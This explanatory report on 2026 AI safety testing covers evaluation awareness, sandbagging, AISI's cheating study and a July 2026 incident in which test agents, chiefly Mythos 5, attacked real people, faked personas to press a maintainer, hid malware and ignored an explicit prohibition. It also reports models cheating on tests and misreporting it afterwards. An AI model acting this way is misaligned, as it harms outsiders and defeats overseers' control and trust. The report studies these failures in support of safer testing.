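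Souly and colleagues did both. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for the early version of Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Models often raised the possibility and then went on as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't show a firm belief.

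Models' suspicion that they are being tested may also be most common in the most important tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy.

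This weakens a reassuring result, because a model may behave well only when it predicts that someone will read the transcript. That could explain the absence of sabotage in AISI's research scenarios, since all four models in the follow-up could reliably distinguish those scenarios from real use when AISI asked.

Evaluation awareness makes alarming results less reliable too. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may treat an attack as a move in a game, and cyber security exercises usually call for attacks. Astra might have held back if it had believed that real people would suffer, so the 29.2% may partly reflect how unconvincing the simulation was.

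Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could hide them, and its developer might then release it with weak safeguards. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, but by December 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted. That is only partly reassuring, because AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task than on small models.

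### Why bad behaviour in a suspected test still counts

Alarming test results matter even if the model suspected it was being tested. A model can't always tell a test from reality, so one that behaves badly whenever it takes a situation for a test will sometimes do so when the consequences are real. A company that puts an agent on the internet therefore needs it to behave well even when it mistakes a real situation for a test. After the July incident, AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI later investigated why the model, Mythos 5, had pursued the attack.

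Souly and colleagues also argue that a test is still a fair guide to real use if a strange task makes the model suspicious, because the same task should make it suspicious there too. The argument fails if the suspicion comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible reply from a tool, because a real workplace wouldn't have those flaws.

Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. Anthropic, which ran simulations in summer 2026 to look for serious misbehaviour by agents, cites an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes such behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of artificial scenarios.

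Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, testers learn little about what it would do unobserved. Bad behaviour still reveals a set of beliefs and instructions under which the model will do harm, though the rate may be quite different in real use.

### Making the scenarios realistic

The best remedy is a simulation that the model being tested can't distinguish from ordinary work. Souly and colleagues began with Petri's standard version, in which the model running the simulation sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake replies. They then studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends and used them to build a close imitation of it, which replaced the standard version.

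To check whether the simulation resembled real use, the researchers took records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the new simulation and standard Petri, it judged the new one less test-like 74% of the time.

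The imitation worked much less well when the task itself was unusual. Models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, and their outputs often cited greater sensitivity and higher stakes than in ordinary programming. Better tools and more natural users can't fix this, because testers have to study high-stakes situations to learn about high-stakes behaviour.

The research method can also miss suspicions that the tested model doesn't voice. When the tested model mentions a test, the model running the simulation can rewind the conversation, so the final version may be one in which the tested model still suspected a test but didn't say so. The researchers think this effect is minor with current models. It could grow if testers reward the simulation for producing transcripts that contain no sign of suspicion.

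The computer system that testers use may also contain clues that the agent is being tested, even when the scenario is convincing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

### From chosen scenarios to ordinary use

AISI got the 29.2% figure by choosing situations in which an attack was tempting and switching off the filters that might have stopped it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Astra attacks outsiders in everyday work. Testers choose tempting situations because random samples of everyday work would contain very few opportunities for serious misbehaviour, and they might run thousands of tasks without learning anything.

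OpenAI found the opposite ranking of the two models when it studied everyday work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. In this simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be right. A model's overall rate of misbehaviour is an average over every kind of task it does:

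overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is the share of tasks of each kind, and r is the rate of misbehaviour in that kind. AISI measured r for a rare and dangerous kind of task, while OpenAI estimated the average for its own staff's programming. Astra could misbehave less often than Sol in routine work but more often in hard cyber challenges where going out of bounds would help. AISI also counted only completed supply-chain attacks, whereas OpenAI's flags can cover many kinds of misbehaviour.

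Turning AISI's figure into a forecast would require knowing how often real tasks resemble its scenarios. If one in 10,000 did, a rate of 29.2% would mean about three attempted attacks per 100,000 tasks, too few to show up reliably in a sample the size of OpenAI's. But a service that handled ten million tasks a day would have about 300 attempted attacks. The filters would stop some of them, and clear instructions would prevent others.

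The share of one in 10,000 is invented, and a government tester can't easily replace it with a real number, because the records of what customers ask agents to do belong to the developers. OpenAI's own sample is also limited, because its staff's programming may not resemble what customers do with the model. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

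## Test environments, cheating and the July 2026 incident

Testers who ask an agent to break into a simulated network must also ensure that it breaks into nothing else. They run it in a test environment, made up of the computers, software and network connections the agent can reach. A good environment gives the agent enough freedom to show its ability, keeps it from harming anyone, and records what it did. These aims conflict. In July 2026, AISI failed to keep its agents away from real people.

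### Freedom, containment and records

Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. AISI builds its sandboxes from virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. A sandbox stops an agent from reaching the testers' other systems. But if the testers give the agent an internet connection, it can send messages and open accounts online without escaping the sandbox.

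Cutting the internet connection makes the test less realistic. A human attacker downloads tools and looks things up, so a model without access may fail a task it could do in real life. Testers can copy useful tools into the sandbox beforehand or permit a short list of websites, but then they have to guess what the model will need. They are most likely to guess wrong when a model finds a new method, which is what they want to know about.

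Keeping records involves a similar compromise. Software can log every command for testers to read later, which is enough to score a run but too late to prevent harm. Preventing harm requires a monitor that blocks actions as they happen. In a cyber test, nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack, so a strict monitor will interrupt permitted actions and lower the score, while a lenient one may miss harmful ones.

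A realistic simulation can also be dangerous, because it gives the model fewer clues about where the exercise ends. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example. The security firm Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

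### AISI's study of cheating

Agents can also cheat to get a better result. On 21 July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models do this in its capture-the-flag puzzles. It defined cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach a goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

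All five models cheated in some of their runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, over 475 runs per model, as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Cheating did not rise or fall consistently with ability, and AISI concluded that the rates depend heavily on how a developer trains its models.

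Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked computers that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer.

AISI found these cases with a monitor, a language model that reads the record of each run and labels suspicious actions. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so the rates are minimums. They include failed attempts.

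The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them afterwards what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that these models may have misunderstood the rules, since a task that calls for hacking can be unclear about which hacking is permitted.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. They often cheated without mentioning it. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that the monitor flagged. In other cases a model's reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway.

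### How cheating inflates a score

Because the scoring program checks only the flag, a model that finds the answer online gets the same mark as one that breaks in. Suppose a model submits the right flag in 50 of 100 runs, and the transcripts show that it cheated in eight of those 50. Its raw score is 50%, but it succeeded without cheating in only 42% of runs. It might have solved some of those eight tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so its real ability lies between the two figures. If the testers discard the eight runs, they get 42 out of 92, or about 46%, which assumes that the discarded tasks were as hard as the rest. They may well have been harder, because failing by the intended route can lead a model to look for a shortcut.

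Hamin and Edelman point out in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's research blog, that people use evaluations to follow trends in ability and inform decisions. An inflated score could therefore lead a government to overestimate a danger, or a company to trust an agent with work it can't do. Cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI.

Reviewers can catch much of this by reading the transcript, where the commands show whether the model got the flag by exploiting the intended weakness or copied it from a web page. The work is slow because one run can contain hundreds of steps. In the autumn, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps reviewers follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

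AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't claim much more than that, because the figures wouldn't reveal cheating that both the monitor and the reviewers had missed.

In one case in the study, AISI had accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. No information leaked, but AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences. Four days after the study came out, another set of agents with hard tasks and an open internet connection began acting against outsiders.

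### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag.

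In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, though that is only about nine runs each.

The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh test, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used these. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used access details that another company's agent had left public.

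In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A diagram in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that the agent had searched the internet for words related to its task and wrongly concluded that the project was part of the exercise. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone publicly identified the change as malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

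The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. Its security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

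AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it did find some limited effects. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code and passed it on to all the project's users.

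Before going public, AISI notified GitHub (the code-sharing site the agents had used), worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI published its account on 4 August and said METR would carry out an independent review.

### Why the agents went out of bounds

According to AISI, the agents were trying to solve the task, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits the earlier case in its cheating study. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

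The instructions also named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not say what the agents could and could not do on the open internet. AISI had thought a warning about this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In its later simulations with GPT-6 Astra, clearer limits greatly reduced attacks, which suggests that a warning might have helped.

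AISI also blames its own judgement of the risk. It had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an internet connection and no cyber filters attacked real targets. He had the benefit of hindsight, and AISI notes that both settings were common among testers. However, AISI's own study of cheating had already described an agent using the internet against AISI.

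### Replaying the attack

On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The researchers replayed the attack from a point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They could do this because, when an agent's record becomes too long for the model to handle, software replaces it with a summary and the agent carries on from there. The researchers edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns inside a Petri simulation.

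The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer. With about four of these pieces included, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 included. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

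The gap between what the model answered and what it did may have a less troubling explanation. A direct question about harm prompts the model to consider it, but during a long task the model may never do so. The records give this some support, since in the runs where models attacked, they had considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. But inattention can't explain an attack after an explicit instruction not to attack. Although there were only three runs and the instruction came from a summary instead of from the user, as limits normally do, an agent that can overlook an explicit prohibition is still dangerous.

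### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

During the incident, Mythos 5 often called the people it was attacking "personas". The summaries it worked from repeated such words, which may have reinforced the mistake. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and then asked the model whether the maintainer was real.

It often gave reasons that proved nothing. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was fake, but many real programmers use such assistants. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

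The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The one-sidedness of the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and anyone reviewing the answers would examine an argument for "simulated" more critically than a bad argument for "real". Anthropic avoided this problem when it studied a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a cyber test. The company showed separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had seen during the attack, without the task history. These copies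 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Since the outputs were the same, something about being in the middle of the task had changed how the model interpreted them.

The cause is still unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access but could not identify a single cause. It found biased reasoning in its training records, but this reasoning did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's theory.

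### Results in other models

To find out whether the behaviour was specific to Mythos 5, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, using the same method as in the Astra study. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it did not. The table shows the results from Järviniemi and colleagues.

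| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
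| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly gave up because it predicted the attack would be too difficult, so it might go further if the attack were easier. The same may be true of Opus 4.8. That model also ran out of space for its reasoning in three-quarters of its runs, so it might have attacked more often in longer ones.

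Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether this reflects better training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic thinks changes to its training are responsible, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI says it can't tell, because the newer models were also much more likely to suggest that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

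Anthropic's own replication of its incident is a reason for caution about AISI's very low rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which were 1% or less. In the replication, these two newer models took severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst of the three in both sets of simulations, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the scenario. The newer models attacked in Anthropic's replication only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, but Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

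### The security changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised to make before resuming the tests. It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests while they run, and it has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

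Under the new approach, staff must justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously the default for cyber ranges. The monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen. AISI also promised extra checks that tests can be solved in the intended way, which would remove one of the pressures the agents faced in July.

AISI called this the first phase of the work and said more remained to be done. It was able to resume most, but not all, of its testing. Later in October it was still expanding its security and monitoring and trying to make its simulations more realistic. It had also begun sharing the incident's transcripts with METR for the outside review. That review is valuable because the existing accounts come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model, although both have been frank about their own failures.

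A monitor has to be hard to mislead. Anthropic tested one that checks transcripts after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the software library because the model's reasoning misled it into treating everything as unreal. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A tester can reduce the risk further with a simple rule that blocks any connection to an address outside the exercise, whatever reason the agent gives.

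Tighter controls may also reduce realism less than testers once feared. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access, partly by building their own tools. Losing access probably hinders weaker models more. But the router mistake in that range shows that configuration errors still happen, so a safe environment needs a second barrier in case the first fails. Other governments are working on this too, and Australia's cyber security website now has guidance on *Securing AI testing environments*.

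### A flaw in the models, the test or both

The case against the test design is strong. The agents could not have reached anyone without an open connection, and a live monitor might have stopped them on the first day. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

There is equally strong evidence that the model was at fault. Five other models had the same connection and left outsiders alone. Mythos 5 attacked in some runs where the instructions were sound, and kept attacking in simulations where it had ample evidence that the target was a real person. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself called the model's behaviour in AISI's test severe. The company had at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, arguing that Claude believed its targets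 were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

The environment and the model both failed, and fixing either might have prevented the attack. Testers should fix the environment first, because they can isolate a network now, while nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its limits. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, AISI (2026) accepts that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

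That remedy doesn't work in ordinary use. A company that uses an agent to answer email or repair software can't cut it off from other people, because the job requires dealing with them. The filters that AISI switched off would block many cyber attacks, but they would not necessarily stop an agent from lying to a colleague or inventing a customer to finish some other task. AISI's experiments covered only cyber security challenges, so how often agents would deceive people this way in ordinary office work is unknown.

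## From test scores to comparisons between models

When a government says that one AI model is eight months behind another, the figure is an estimate based on test scores. Testers run the models on a set of tasks, decide how much computing each may use, combine the scores into an estimate of ability and convert the difference between models into months. Each step involves a choice, and a different choice can change the result by several months.

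### How much a few runs can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, but its true success rate remains uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². A standard 95% confidence interval excludes any rate that would produce 12 straight successes less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹² = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.74, so the result is compatible with any true rate from about 74% to 100%.

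The uncertainty is even greater when a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in three of its first ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Tests with many short tasks give narrower intervals. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 capture-the-flag puzzles. The standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or about 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 45%. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Which of these two is the better attacker also depends on the test. Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far models can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of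 the Chrome browser into working attacks.

Readers also have to check what the error bars on a chart mean. CAISI's bar charts of GLM-5.2's scores show one standard error, while its charts of ability over time show 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data.

Testers can narrow an interval by running a model more times, but every run costs money. The AI Security Institute has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

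### When the testers stop the clock

If a model scores too low because it ran out of computing, repeating the test will not correct the score. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how agents' scores changed when they had far larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks were solved only when agents had ten million tokens or more. On public software engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by about 25%.

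An agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model with the necessary skill may fail them because it runs out of tokens. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models gain more from a higher token limit than older ones do, so the limit affects how fast progress appears to be. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five, even though the same models were tested at both limits.

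Extra computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Testers must also decide how many answers a model may submit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and repeated attempts improved performance on every benchmark. Some improvement is expected from chance alone, as with repeated attacks on a safeguard. Counting the best attempt is reasonable for a cyber attack, because attackers can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again, but less reasonable for medical advice, because a patient may not know which of several answers is right.

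AISI addresses this problem by publishing a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of computing power used, instead of a single score. The low end indicates what someone with little money could do with the model, and the high end is a better guide to what a hostile state could do.

Different bodies may also count tokens differently. AISI's study counted everything the model read and wrote. CAISI uses weighted tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 500,000 tokens and, by repeatedly rereading its growing record, takes in ten million, of which one million are new. It has used 10.5 million tokens on a plain count but 930,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens per puzzle may therefore be less restrictive than it looks next to AISI's usual 2.5 million.

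### Which tasks a score stands for

A benchmark score can estimate either how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, the publication NIST AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state which of the two they are estimating and disclose their statistical model and assumptions.

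Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error. If a model gives the same answers to 200 questions every time, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 200 questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on questions of that kind in general. Zero Energy is an extreme case, since it is a single network. With more runs, AISI would be surer of how often GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network, but would learn little about how the model would do on others.

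CAISI's figures show why it helps to state the assumptions. Its standard errors for ExploitBench are about one percentage point. That looks too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because the benchmark covers only 41 flaws in one piece of software. The standard errors seem to describe benchmark accuracy. A reader who took them for generalized accuracy would be far too confident about how the models would do on flaws in other programs.

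NIST AI 800-3 demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. The estimates can also reveal weak questions. When NIST applied the method to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the writers' labels were wrong.

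### Estimating ability and difficulty together

CAISI's comparisons rest on a related method, item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 27%. If a is 2, those chances are 88% and 12%.

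The testers put all the results into a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer then searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a task is. A task that only the strongest models complete gets a high difficulty score, and a model that completes such tasks gets a high ability score.

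The method can also handle missing results, because the difficulties of the tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only some of a set of 285 puzzles and estimated its overall score of 32% from those results.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a is the same for every task. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. One drawback is that a faulty question, which strong models fail as often as weak ones, counts as much as a good one. Any version with a single ability figure can also hide uneven abilities, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyber attacks can get the same figure as one that is average at both.

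CAISI publishes its ability estimates on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of completing a task. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of completing a task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time.

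### Turning a gap in ability into months

To express a gap in months, testers need to know how fast the best models are improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model has an ability of 3.0 on the formula's scale and a Chinese model has 2.2, a gap of 0.8. If the best American models gain 0.10 a month, they were at 2.2 eight months ago, so the Chinese model is eight months behind. If they gain only 0.08 a month, the same test results put the Chinese model ten months behind.

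CAISI gets the rate by fitting a straight line through frontier models, which it defines as those more capable than every earlier model from the same country. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it started the line at OpenAI's o1, when reasoning models arrived. If progress was slower before o1, an earlier start would flatten the line and make every estimated lag longer.

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated gap between models much more than sampling error does. If 460 points correspond to about eight months, the frontier gains nearly 60 points a month, so CAISI's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability equals about half a month of progress. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own published results would put V4 Pro level with American models about two months older, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

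### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison with Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

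In the security tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

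Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is a good reason not to let those DeepSeek models handle a company's email. But CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general, and not all Chinese models turned out to share the weakness. Ten months later, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded.

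In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In the May 2026 evaluation, the most capable Chinese model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a lag of about eight months.

CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test. Whether the model refused depended on how testers put the request. It refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a software attack step by step.

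Less than a week after NIST (2026) published that assessment on 17 July, the British and American testers published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They tested the model before its weights were public and could run only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it never gained control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

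Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but one success shows that the task can be done with a model that Moonshot was about to release for anyone to download. The testers' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide interval because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISI, the American centre, published its assessment on 17 September, before it stopped publishing its research. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their own findings about the model's safeguards were harsher. In their tests, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts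 but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast, though CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help develop attacks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). How much ability a model gains when its score doubles depends on the starting score. On CAISI's scale, going from 10% to 20% is a gain of about 140 points, and going from 40% to 80% is a gain of about 310.

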